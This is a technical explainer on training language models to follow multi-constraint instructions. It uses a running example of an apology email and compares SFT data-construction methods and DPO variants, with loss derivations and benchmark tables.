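SFT adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the target responses become more probable. Han and Huang (2026) give the standard form in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*:

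L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Each of the n training examples pairs an instruction xᵢ with a target response yᵢ. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token.

Suppose the target for the shop's request is the email to Ms Okafor, corrected so that it opens "Hello Ms Okafor. I am so sorry that your parcel is late."

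After "Hello Ms Okafor", the model might initially give the full stop a probability of 0.2 and the comma 0.7. Raising the full stop to 0.8 lowers that token's term in the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising "parcel" from 0.2 to 0.8 in the next sentence lowers the loss by the same amount, although "package" would have suited the shop just as well. Training on this loss makes the whole compliant response more probable, but the loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that made it compliant from the rest.

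The loss also carries no information about near misses. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of the full stop pushes down the alternatives, especially the most probable ones. The comma therefore drops the most here, but a line break after the name also becomes less likely, even though it would have met the constraint. The data contain neither an email with one stray comma nor an email that breaks all five constraints, so training provides no signal that the first is better than the second.

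The model has to learn the connection between instruction and response from many examples, in which responses contain no commas when the prompt bans them and use ordinary punctuation otherwise. The training data therefore matters more than the loss, which hardly differs between the methods below.

### Adding constraints from easy to hard

The most direct way to get complex instructions is to take simple ones and add constraints. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Conifer*, began with 6,000 user requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher at every step. Applied to "Write an email to a customer whose parcel is late", the procedure would run roughly as follows:

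1. GPT-4 rewrites the request in at least three ways, keeping the customer and the parcel.
2. It lists possible constraints for each version, such as a warm tone or a new delivery date.
3. It writes up to five instructions for each version, each with more constraints than the last.
4. It removes instructions that lack necessary context and deals with constraints that conflict.
5. It answers the instructions that remain.

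GPT-4 tended to add constraints on content and had trouble including constraints on format or numbers, so a ban on commas, for example, would rarely have come up. Sun and colleagues therefore had it add format and numerical constraints to 1,000 of the instructions, using 32 that they had reviewed by hand to make sure they differed from those in the tests.

Each conversation contains all the instructions that come from one version of a request, starting with the easiest, so the model learns to answer the five-constraint email with the simpler emails already in its context. There are 10,302 of these conversations and another 3,304 that contain feedback. In some of the feedback conversations, GPT-4 explains within its answer how it met the format and number constraints. In others, it criticises a response to one of the hardest instructions and then writes a new response. The model was trained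 on these 13,606 conversations and 53,000 from ShareGPT.

The feedback conversations seem to matter more than the order of difficulty levels. After this training, Mistral-7B met every constraint in 50.8% of IFEval's prompts under loose scoring, compared with 43.4% after training on ShareGPT alone. Shuffling the difficulty levels lowered the score to 48.6%, reversing them to 49.9%, and presenting each instruction separately to 46.2%. Leaving out the feedback conversations lowered it to 44.2%, which removed most of the gain.

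On FollowBench, models trained on shuffled conversations even scored higher than those trained on ordered ones for instructions with four or five constraints (38.2% against 35.6%). The paper's results give modest support to the easy-to-hard progression, which Sun and colleagues present as a central part of the method.

### Reading constraints off a response

Back-translation derives constraints from an existing response and adds them to the instruction. Suppose a dataset pairs a plain request for an email about a late parcel with a finished email. A script can count the email's 47 words and add "Write fewer than 60 words" to the request. If the email has no commas, the script can also add a ban on them. A language model can describe the tone as warm, and that becomes another constraint. Nobody has to write a new response, because the existing one already meets the new constraints.

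In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Crab this way. They sampled 4,500 instruction-response pairs from four public datasets, keeping only responses of more than 300 words so that the constraints would have plenty to describe. Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote most of the constraints and then checked each one against the response. Scripts produced six types of constraint, including length, keywords and punctuation. Randomly combining the constraints gave 13,500 training examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

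According to Qi and colleagues, the method also avoids the loss of quality that constraints can cause in a teacher's writing. They asked Llama 3 70B Instruct to answer 100 instructions with and without their constraints. A GPT-4o judge gave the constrained answers full marks less often for engagement, clarity, fluency and coherence. In one example, the constrained answer contained unfilled placeholders such as "[database name]".

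Qi and colleagues also trained the model in reverse, to predict the constraints c from the instruction x and the response y:

L = α · [−log p(y | x, c)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(c | x, y)]

Training on Crab set α to 0 for 70% of the time and to 1 for the rest, so the model spent most of its training on the reverse objective (naming constraints) and the remainder on the forward objective (meeting them). Mistral-7B averaged 54.5% across IFEval's four accuracies with both objectives, 52.1% without the reverse objective and 53.9% without the forward one.

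The last figure is surprising because the model was trained to answer ordinary requests from ShareGPT and to identify the constraints in Crab's instructions, but never to answer those instructions. It scored well above the 46.3% that Sun and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B trained on ShareGPT alone. Much of the benefit may come from learning what constraints mean rather than from copying compliant responses.

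Back-translation rarely produces style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare, because few ordinary assistant replies are written that way. On FollowBench, the model trained on Crab did much worse than Conifer's model on style instructions, but better on instructions that mixed several types of constraint.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method up to about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote constraints for this dataset, called VerInstruct, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote code to check the hard constraints. The dataset is for reinforcement learning, so its instructions come with checks instead of target responses, and there is no SFT gain to report.

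### Keeping only responses that pass a check

Programs can also filter what a teacher writes. In AutoIF, the method that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, the teacher writes the programs as well. The researchers supply a few constraints by hand, such as answering only with words that begin with B, and the teacher invents more. For the shop's ban on commas, it might write this function:

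```python
def evaluate(response):
    return "," not in response
```

The teacher would also write test cases, for example that "Hello Ms Okafor." should pass and "Dear Ms Okafor," should fail. Since either the functions or the test cases could be wrong, the teacher writes several of each. A function is kept if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case is kept if more than half of the functions return its expected result. The teacher then describes each function in words, and a separate model compares that description with the original constraint. If the function above were missing its "not", the description would be "use a comma", and the constraint would be removed from the dataset because the two contradict each other.

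Dong and colleagues attached each surviving constraint to random requests from ShareGPT and had the teacher write several responses to each. They used a response as a training target if it passed more than half of the functions. Raising the required pass rate to 80% gave the best performance, but performance fell at 100%, which left less data.

With Qwen2-72B as the teacher, the method reduced about 123,000 candidates to 10,000 training examples; with GPT-4, it reduced 210,000 to 25,000. It covers only hard constraints, and its handwritten constraints appear one at a time, whereas Crab's examples combine about seven each.

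### Taking real requests apart

AutoIF builds its constraints from a handwritten list. In *ULTRAIF*, An, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wanted constraints closer to those people set in practice, including ones that only a reader can judge. Their method starts with complete requests, such as the shop's, and breaks them into parts.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct removes one constraint at a time and writes a question to check it. For example, it removes "in a warm tone" from the shop's request, changing nothing else, and writes the question "Is the email written in a warm tone?" An and colleagues then trained a smaller "composer" model, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to take the simpler request and produce the original one with its question.

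After training, the composer can add constraints to new requests. Given a plain request for a notice about a closed road, it might specify the readers or the number of paragraphs. Feeding its output back in adds another constraint and another question. The teacher then writes several responses to the finished instruction and uses the questions to pick a good one. The main experiment used 10,000 examples.

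### Extracting many constraints at once

*RECAST* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas to produce longer lists of constraints. Eight scripts extract hard constraints from an existing response, and language models propose soft ones. The scripts could extract the corrected email's 47 words, five sentences, lack of commas and a few keywords, and a model could add its warm tone, apology and intended reader. A filter removes any constraint that the response does not meet.

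Models then select constraints that fit together and work them into the request. Several models each write a version of the new request, and a vote decides which to keep. Unlike back-translation, RECAST also replaces the response, again with several candidates and a vote. The dataset has 30,000 examples and covers 15 types of constraint, each with a program or a model to check it.

### How much the training added

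The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts whose responses met every constraint under loose scoring (prompt-level accuracy). All scores were measured after SFT and before any further training. The "general data" column gives the score of the same base model after fine-tuning on ShareGPT alone. The Conifer and Crab data were mixed with ShareGPT conversations.

| Constraint data | Examples | Teacher | Base model | General data | Constraint data |
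|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 13,606 | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| Crab | 13,500 | Llama 3 70B | Mistral-7B | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| AutoIF | 10,000 | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-7B | 33.5 | 44.5 |
| AutoIF | 25,000 | GPT-4 | Qwen2-7B | 33.5 | 52.9 |
| UltraIF | 10,000 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 58.6 |
| UltraIF | 175,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| RECAST | 30,000 | Several models | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 76.3 |
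| RECAST | 30,000 | Several models | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 73.4 |

Every dataset improved on general data by 4 to 30 points, but the rows cannot be used to rank the datasets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.3% with ShareGPT data in An and colleagues' experiment and 46.4% in Liu and colleagues', so training details alone can shift a score by eight points. Qi and colleagues also took their figure for general data from Sun and colleagues instead of measuring it again.

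AutoIF's gain depends heavily on the baseline. Qwen2-7B scored 43.6% before any fine-tuning and lost ten points when trained on ShareGPT. The AutoIF version with the Qwen2-72B teacher scored 11 points above the ShareGPT model but less than one point above the original model.

With 10,000 examples, UltraIF raised accuracy from 44.0% to 54.0% under strict scoring, but by only four points under loose scoring. Part of what the model learned was therefore probably to leave out extras that loose scoring does not penalize, which is still useful if a program reads the output. Accuracy on FollowBench did not improve (59.6% before and 59.5% after).

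With 175,000 examples, the same base model came close to Meta's own instruction-tuned version on IFEval (72.5% against 74.9%). It was well behind on the third turn of Multi-IF conversations (42.2% against 51.3%).

RECAST has the highest scores, but much of its lead may come from the data it started with. Liu and colleagues trained the same base models on eight other datasets, including Tülu 3 Persona IF. Llama 3.1 8B trained on that dataset scored 73.9% on IFEval, 2.4 points below the version trained on RECAST, and Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher with it than with RECAST. On RECAST's own test, the models trained on Tülu 3 Persona IF have averages identical to those of the models that Liu and colleagues label "without RECAST". This suggests that RECAST's examples were built from Tülu 3 Persona IF. If so, the added constraints raised the averages on that test by about four points.

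Even after SFT, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in only 18.5% of instructions at the easiest of the test's four difficulty levels and 4.5% at the hardest. It usually satisfied the soft constraints, as judged by GPT-4o, but failed on the hard constraints.

Conifer performed less well in other studies. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on it, the model scored 43.6% on IFEval, compared with 46.4% for ShareGPT. An and colleagues also found that Conifer did worse than ShareGPT under loose scoring, though it did better under strict scoring. They used only Conifer's 13,000 conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues had added four times as much general data.

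### Changing how the model reads constraints

In *Enhancing Complex Instruction Following for Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Contexts Fine-tuning*, Lu, Bai and colleagues (2025) kept the Crab data and, rather than adding more, changed how the model processes it during training. They start from evidence that models give too little attention to some constraints in a long instruction. Their method, MISO (multi-input, single-output), also presents each constraint separately to make it harder to overlook.

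For the shop's request, the model would receive seven inputs in parallel: the full request, five versions of the basic task with one constraint each, and the task with no constraints. The model processes each input independently. All seven then contribute to one response, the corrected email, which satisfies them all.

The simplest way to combine the inputs would be to let each new token attend to all of them at once, but this leaves too little attention for the text the model has already written. If that text and each input attract equal attention, the text's share falls from half with one input to an eighth with seven, and the model can lose track of the sentence it is writing. In one test of this design, the output was just "1. 2. 3. 4".

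MISO avoids this by calculating attention separately for each input and averaging the results:

output = (1/n) Σᵢ Attention(Q, [Kᵢ, K_out], [Vᵢ, V_out])

Q holds the vectors q of the response tokens, and K holds the vectors k that attention compares them with. V holds the information that attention passes on. The subscript i refers to one of the n inputs, and "out" refers to the response so far. The response still gets half of the attention in each of the seven calculations, so it also gets half in the average. A single constraint also gets as much weight as the full request.

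All of this happens only in training. Afterwards the model reads an ordinary prompt in the ordinary way.

Llama 3 8B's average across IFEval's four accuracies rose from 48.1% with standard SFT to 52.1% with MISO, and Mistral-7B's rose from 45.5% to 50.2%. The extra single-constraint inputs do not explain these gains by themselves, because Llama 3 8B's average fell to 45.1% when Lu and colleagues added them to the data as separate examples and used standard SFT.

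The low baseline is a reason for some caution about the Mistral result. Qi and colleagues got 52.1% from Mistral-7B on the same data without their reverse objective, which is higher than MISO's score.

For requests that do not divide neatly into constraints, such as those where a later step depends on an earlier one, a second version of MISO cuts the text into up to four consecutive pieces. Lu and colleagues tested it with 12,800 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, treating the request and the reasoning as one long input. Llama 3 8B scored 48.2% on ComplexBench, compared with 46.0% after standard SFT. The gains were about three points or more on *and* and *chain* instructions. They were close to zero on *selection*, where cutting up the input would be expected to help least because the model has to connect a condition with the right branch.

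### Errors from the teacher

A model fine-tuned on a teacher's responses also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher meets each constraint independently 95% of the time, it fully complies with an instruction with seven constraints only about 70% of the time. The other 30% of its responses would train the student to break constraints.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on responses that didn't match the instructions lowered scores. When they added RECAST's constraints to the instructions but kept the old responses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 18.3% on their test, compared with 27.0% with the original data and 30.5% with new instructions and new responses. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mismatched data cut the score almost in half, from 26.8% to 13.9%.

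This raises a concern about back-translation, which also adds constraints and keeps the old response. Constraints taken from a response should fit it, but the extraction can go wrong. One of Crab's published samples is an answer about solving a Rubik's cube, with a constraint that every word must have at least 15 characters. No word in the answer is that long. Another constraint limits the sequence to ten moves because the answer says it has ten, but it actually has 13. Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 examples by hand and found little noise, so errors like these may be uncommon. Still, models trained on Crab averaged only about 14% on RECAST's test, similar to models trained on the mismatched data.

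AutoIF addresses this problem by running code on every response, which is more dependable than asking the teacher to check its own work. Flawed responses can still get through, since a response needs to pass only a majority of the functions. UltraIF and RECAST rely on models to judge soft constraints, so a teacher that misinterprets "warm" when writing a response may make the same mistake when checking it. A teacher can also correct responses instead of only selecting them.

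The other obvious remedy is a stronger teacher, but the evidence for it is mixed. Replacing Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 in AutoIF raised the student's IFEval score by eight points, but GPT-4 also supplied two and a half times as many examples. An and colleagues found that replacing a 70-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the student's strict IFEval accuracy from 54.0% to 55.8% and its accuracy on the third turn of Multi-IF from 22.3% to 28.1%. Both benchmarks use programs to check constraints. On FollowBench, where a model judges the responses, the student's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 55.9%.

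### Constraints that conflict

Adding constraints automatically can produce requests that no response can satisfy. Dong and colleagues give the example of a news article limited to two words. Training on such a request and its response teaches the model to ignore either the task or the constraint.

Most of the methods deal with conflicting constraints by filtering. In Conifer, GPT-4 looks for conflicts after it has combined the constraints. In AutoIF, the teacher rates how well the constraint, request and response go together on a scale from 1 to 10, and anything below 8 is discarded. RECAST has a model choose a compatible set of constraints before it writes the instruction. An and colleagues argue that UltraIF can skip this step because its composer learned from real user requests. That makes conflicts less likely, but a composer that adds constraints one after another can still produce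 a combination that no person would ask for.

Back-translation is the neatest way to ensure that constraints can all be satisfied together, because it derives them from an existing response that already meets them. This guarantee holds only if the constraints are extracted accurately, as the example of the 15-character words shows.

### Effects on other abilities

Fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for everything else, so training on constraints could damage its knowledge or reasoning. Peng and colleagues consider SFT especially likely to do this because it pushes the model towards patterns in the data, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens responses the model can already produce.

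The results vary a lot between datasets. After training on Crab and ShareGPT, Mistral-7B's score fell from 62.3% to 59.8% on the knowledge test MMLU but rose from 37.2% to 46.6% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Its average over seven general tests rose slightly, from 52.9% to 53.7%.

RECAST looks worse for general performance. Liu and colleagues say that it improves constraint following without sacrificing performance on traditional benchmarks, but their average includes IFEval and FollowBench, which test instruction following. On the four other tests, which cover knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B averages 26.4% after SFT on RECAST and 36.6% after SFT on ShareGPT. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 36.7% and 41.3%.

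The largest drop is on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.7%, little better than guessing. The model may have stopped answering in the required format rather than lost the knowledge. Either problem would matter to a developer who wanted to use the model for other tasks.

The usual remedy is to mix in general data, as Sun and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues likewise credit ShareGPT with keeping Qwen2-7B's other abilities intact under AutoIF. After SFT, the model's MMLU score was unchanged at 64.4% and its GSM8K score had risen from 71.1% to 74.1%.

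Their own baseline makes that explanation doubtful. Qwen2-7B fell to 59.8% on MMLU and 59.4% on GSM8K when trained on ShareGPT alone. AutoIF took user requests from ShareGPT but had the teacher write new responses, which more likely explain the better scores. ShareGPT's original replies come from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating them can make a newer model worse.

General data helps only if it is good, and a small amount may be enough. Han and Huang scored training examples by how much each one helped a model with related tasks when placed in the prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, a general dataset. The model scored 63.5% on MMLU and 55.2% on GSM8K, compared with 61.8% and 47.5% after training on the whole dataset. On a second dataset, however, the full data gave the better GSM8K score, and neither dataset focuses on constraints. Still, the result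 suggests that a developer who wants to protect a model's other abilities should choose the general examples as carefully as the constrained ones.

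## DPO on responses that meet more or fewer constraints

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only compliant responses to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also gives it near misses to avoid. For the shop's request, the two emails in a preference pair might differ by one character. The preferred email opens "Hello Ms Okafor. I am so sorry that your parcel is late", and the rejected one has a comma after the name instead of a full stop.

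A preference pair records which response is better but not by how much. The DPO loss has the same form whether a developer pairs the compliant email with one that breaks a single constraint or one that breaks all five.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shortcut for the older procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, people choose between pairs of responses. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to get high rewards without moving too far from its starting point.

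Let θ₀ be the weights before this training, usually those of a model that has been through SFT, and θ the weights during it. The model with weights θ₀ stays fixed and serves as the reference. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to instruction x, the older procedure maximises:

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

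p(y | x; θ) = p(y | x; θ₀) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀)] + β log Z(x)

The next step is a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a probability. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

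P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the log-ratios of the two responses, that is, log [p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀)] for each. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

L = −log σ(β h⁺ − β h⁻)

DPO doesn't require training a reward model, because the log-ratios take its place. Once the pairs exist, the training step only calculates the probabilities of two finished responses under two models, without generating text.

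Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred email's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the rejected one's to −3, the preferred email becomes about seven times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted in proportion to σ(−margin). The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates widely have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. They tested DPO with models of up to six billion parameters on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, but not on lists of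 constraints.

### When both responses become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If they are −10 and −15 instead of +2 and −3, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the preferred email is now about 22,000 times less probable than before training, and the rejected one about 3.3 million times less probable. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, other, unchecked emails must have become more likely, and some of them may contain commas.

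*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can drift this way. The loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. The logarithm is also very steep near zero, so small reductions in an already tiny probability keep lowering the loss.

They observed the drift in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which they trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and the rejected one fell faster. Training normally uses far fewer passes, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size. An and colleagues saw both log-ratios fall below zero in the third round of DPO in UltraIF, the method that uses a trained composer to add constraints.

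Many developers therefore add an SFT term for the preferred response:

L = −log σ(β h⁺ − β h⁻) − α log p(y⁺ | x; θ)

The preferred email's log-probability is 12 lower in the bad case than in the good one, so with α = 1 the loss is 12 higher.

α is hard to choose. In the update, DPO gives the preferred response a weight of at most β, and the SFT term adds a weight of α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong, and its share grows as the model separates the preferred and rejected responses. In Cho and colleagues' long run, this combination pushed the preferred responses towards a probability of 1 and moved the model far from the reference. Their analysis of the loss also shows that α values of 0.01 and 0.1 are too small to fix the original problem.

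Their alternative, Bounded DPO (BDPO), changes how the rejected response enters the loss. It replaces that response's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

λ p(y⁻ | x; θ) + (1 − λ) p(y⁻ | x; θ₀)

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Once the rejected response is very unlikely, the loss can fall much further only if the preferred response becomes more likely. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the preferred response keeps at least (1 − λ) of its original probability, or half when λ is 0.5.

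An and colleagues switched their third round to another loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA):

L = −log σ(β h⁺) − ½ [log σ(−β h⁺) + log σ(−β h⁻)]

NCA compares each log-ratio with zero instead of comparing the two log-ratios only with each other. A log-ratio is zero when the trained model gives the response the same probability as the reference model does. The table applies all four losses to the worked example, with β = 0.1. S is the SFT loss on the preferred email before training.

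| Loss | Before training | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −10 and −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | S + 0.69 | S − 1.53 | S + 10.47 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| NCA | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.57 |

Only plain DPO gives the last two columns the same loss. The other three all make the bad case worse than no training.

To test whether this affects compliance, Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen models on UltraFeedback, starting with SFT on the preferred responses, and evaluated them on IFEval. The figures are prompt-level accuracy, the percentage of prompts whose responses met every constraint under strict scoring. DPOP is an earlier variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

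| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 16.5 | not reported |
| DPO | 18.7 | 66.9 |
| DPOP | 20.1 | 67.3 |
| DPO with SFT term | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| BDPO | 21.3 | 69.5 |

BDPO scored 2.6 points above DPO on both models, a difference of 14 of IFEval's 541 prompts. It beat DPO with an SFT term by seven or eight prompts. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so leads this small could be partly due to chance. The λ of 0.5 was also the best of the values they tried on the same benchmark, which may slightly inflate BDPO's score. Plain DPO still improved on SFT, so any change in the probabilities did not cancel the benefit.

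The evidence from UltraIF is similar. In the third round, plain DPO lowered the LiveBench score by 1.5 points and Multi-IF accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but raised strict IFEval accuracy by 1.7 points. An and colleagues attribute the losses to the falling log-ratios, which is plausible, though most of the losses are tiny. Replacing DPO with NCA in that round improved every score, raising strict IFEval accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and LiveBench from 45.7% to 49.5%.

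### Where the pairs come from

The simplest source of pairs is a checker that the developer already has. For AutoIF, Dong and colleagues reused the teacher's checking functions. They labelled responses that passed more than half of the functions as preferred and those that passed none as rejected. They left out the cases in between, which makes it less likely that a pair depends on one faulty function. They also made short pairs from the functions' test cases. For the ban on commas, "Hello Ms Okafor." might be preferred to "Dear Ms Okafor,".

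These pairs are offline, meaning that the responses exist before DPO begins. The teacher wrote them, so their mistakes may differ from the student's usual mistakes. In the online version, the fine-tuned student writes several responses to each request and the functions score them. DPO then trains the student on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated student. If the student often puts a comma after a customer's name, online pairs will contain that mistake, but fewer will once the student stops making it.

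UltraIF uses yes-or-no questions instead of functions, so its pairs can also cover soft constraints such as a warm tone. Its composer adds constraints between rounds, so each round is harder than the last. The model from one round becomes the reference for the next, which resets both log-ratios to zero. Over three rounds, the model can therefore move further from its SFT version than the penalty would encourage in a single round.

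For Conifer's DPO stage, Sun and colleagues used UltraFeedback, in which the preferred response is the better one overall. Its pairs are not built around constraints. Other methods create pairs by changing the instruction instead of the response.

### Pairs that teach the wrong difference

Two emails that a model writes independently usually differ in more than compliance. The one without commas might have 30 words and be curt, while the one with a comma has 55 and offers a refund. DPO makes the whole first email more probable relative to the second, including its length and curtness.

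Some of these differences are systematic, so they don't average out over thousands of pairs as many random differences would. For example, a longer email has more places for a comma, so a checker that rejects commas will tend to pass short emails more often. The model can then reduce its loss by writing less, without learning much about punctuation.

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of irrelevant differences between preferred and rejected responses with two artificial tasks. One task asked for a set number of letters, such as 12 copies of "a", in either upper or lower case. The rejected responses had the wrong number of letters, in lower case. The preferred responses had the right number, in upper case in one set of pairs and in lower case in the other. The model trained on the upper-case set quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well than the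 model trained on the lower-case set.

In the other task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and each rejected response lacked one of them. The preferred response always contained both, but training improved accuracy only when it told the same story as the rejected response, and reduced accuracy when it told a different one. The letter task exaggerates the problem because every preferred response in the first set used capitals, but the story task is closer to what happens when developers sample responses independently.

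SPaR avoids most of these differences by correcting the failed response instead of looking for another one. Cheng and colleagues use two copies of a model, an actor that answers requests and a refiner that judges and corrects the answers. They first fine-tune both on data from a stronger model. In each round:

1. The actor writes several responses to a complex instruction.
2. The refiner judges each response several times, and the majority verdict counts.
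3. For a response that fails, the refiner writes several revisions and judges those too.
4. If none passes, the refiner revises the revisions, and the search continues along the branches of a tree until one succeeds.
5. The successful revision becomes the preferred response and the original failure becomes the rejected one.

DPO trains the actor on these pairs, and SFT trains the refiner on its successful corrections and on judgements that match the majority. The process runs for three rounds of 10,000 instructions each.

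DPO has this benefit because its update adds the gradient for the preferred response and subtracts the gradient for the rejected one. If the two emails differ only by one comma, the gradients from their shared text nearly cancel, and most of the remaining update affects the punctuation after "Okafor". SFT on the corrected email would have spread the update over every word.

SPaR's real pairs are less closely matched than that, with an average text similarity of 0.90 between the two responses, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled pairs. Still, when Cheng and colleagues left out the refined responses, Llama 3 8B's strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell by 2.6 points and its FollowBench score by 3.1. Leaving out the tree search lowered the scores by 2.0 and 1.7 points, perhaps because the hardest cases need several revisions.

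They also compared SPaR with SELF, a method that fine-tunes a model on refined responses without using the rejected ones. After three rounds, SELF reached 76.0% on the strict IFEval measure and SPaR 78.0%. So the refined responses were useful by themselves, and contrasting them with the rejected ones probably helped further.

The weak point is the refiner's judgement. On 200 test cases, the final refiner accepted 90.5% of its own corrections, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0%, so at least one in eight of the corrections that the refiner accepted would have failed GPT-4o's check. When the refiner wrongly accepts a correction, a non-compliant response can become the preferred one in a pair. For a hard constraint such as the ban on commas, a program could check the final revision using little compute.

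### Gains over the SFT stage

The table compares each model after SFT and after DPO. The IFEval columns give prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring. The FollowBench columns give constraint-level accuracy, except in the two Mistral rows, where they give the share of responses that meet every constraint. In the ShareGPT row, Sun and colleagues applied the same DPO stage to a model that had not been trained on Conifer's data.

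| Method | Base model | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: DPO | FollowBench: SFT | FollowBench: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF, Qwen2-72B teacher, offline | Qwen2-7B | 44.5 | 44.7 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| AutoIF, Qwen2-72B teacher, online | Qwen2-7B | 44.5 | 46.6 | 53.3 | 56.6 |
| AutoIF, GPT-4 teacher, offline | Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 59.3 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| AutoIF, GPT-4 teacher, online | Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
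| UltraIF, 70B teacher | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| UltraIF, 8B teacher | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 64.1 | 55.9 | 58.6 |
| UltraIF, 8B teacher, more data | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 75.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| SPaR | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 79.9 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| SPaR | GLM-4-9B-Chat | 71.5 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Conifer | Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| ShareGPT only | Mistral-7B | 43.4 | 48.2 | 42.9 | 47.7 |

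DPO raised the IFEval score in every row, by between 0.2 and 6.7 points. It also raised the score on FollowBench, which includes more soft constraints, in all but one row, usually by less than three points.

Dong and colleagues conclude that online pairs are more effective than offline ones. That holds with Qwen2-72B as the teacher, where offline pairs added almost nothing on IFEval. With GPT-4 as the teacher, offline pairs produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval. Online pairs added only 0.2 points there, though they reversed a small loss on FollowBench. GPT-4 supplied 15,000 pairs and Qwen2-72B only 4,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference between teachers.

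They also report that a 64th of the GPT-4 pairs, fewer than 250, was enough to reach nearly 55% on IFEval. The 11.4-point gain they describe is relative to the original Qwen2-7B. SFT with the full GPT-4 data had already reached 52.9%, so if DPO on these pairs followed that stage, it added only about two points.

Part of SPaR's gain from DPO made up for a drop during SFT. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.6% before training, 75.4% after SFT and 79.9% after DPO, a net gain of 2.3 points. Under strict scoring, it improved at both stages, from 70.6% to 73.4% after SFT and 78.0% after DPO. The three rounds of DPO added 2.4, 1.3 and 0.9 points, so just over half of the DPO gain came in the first round.

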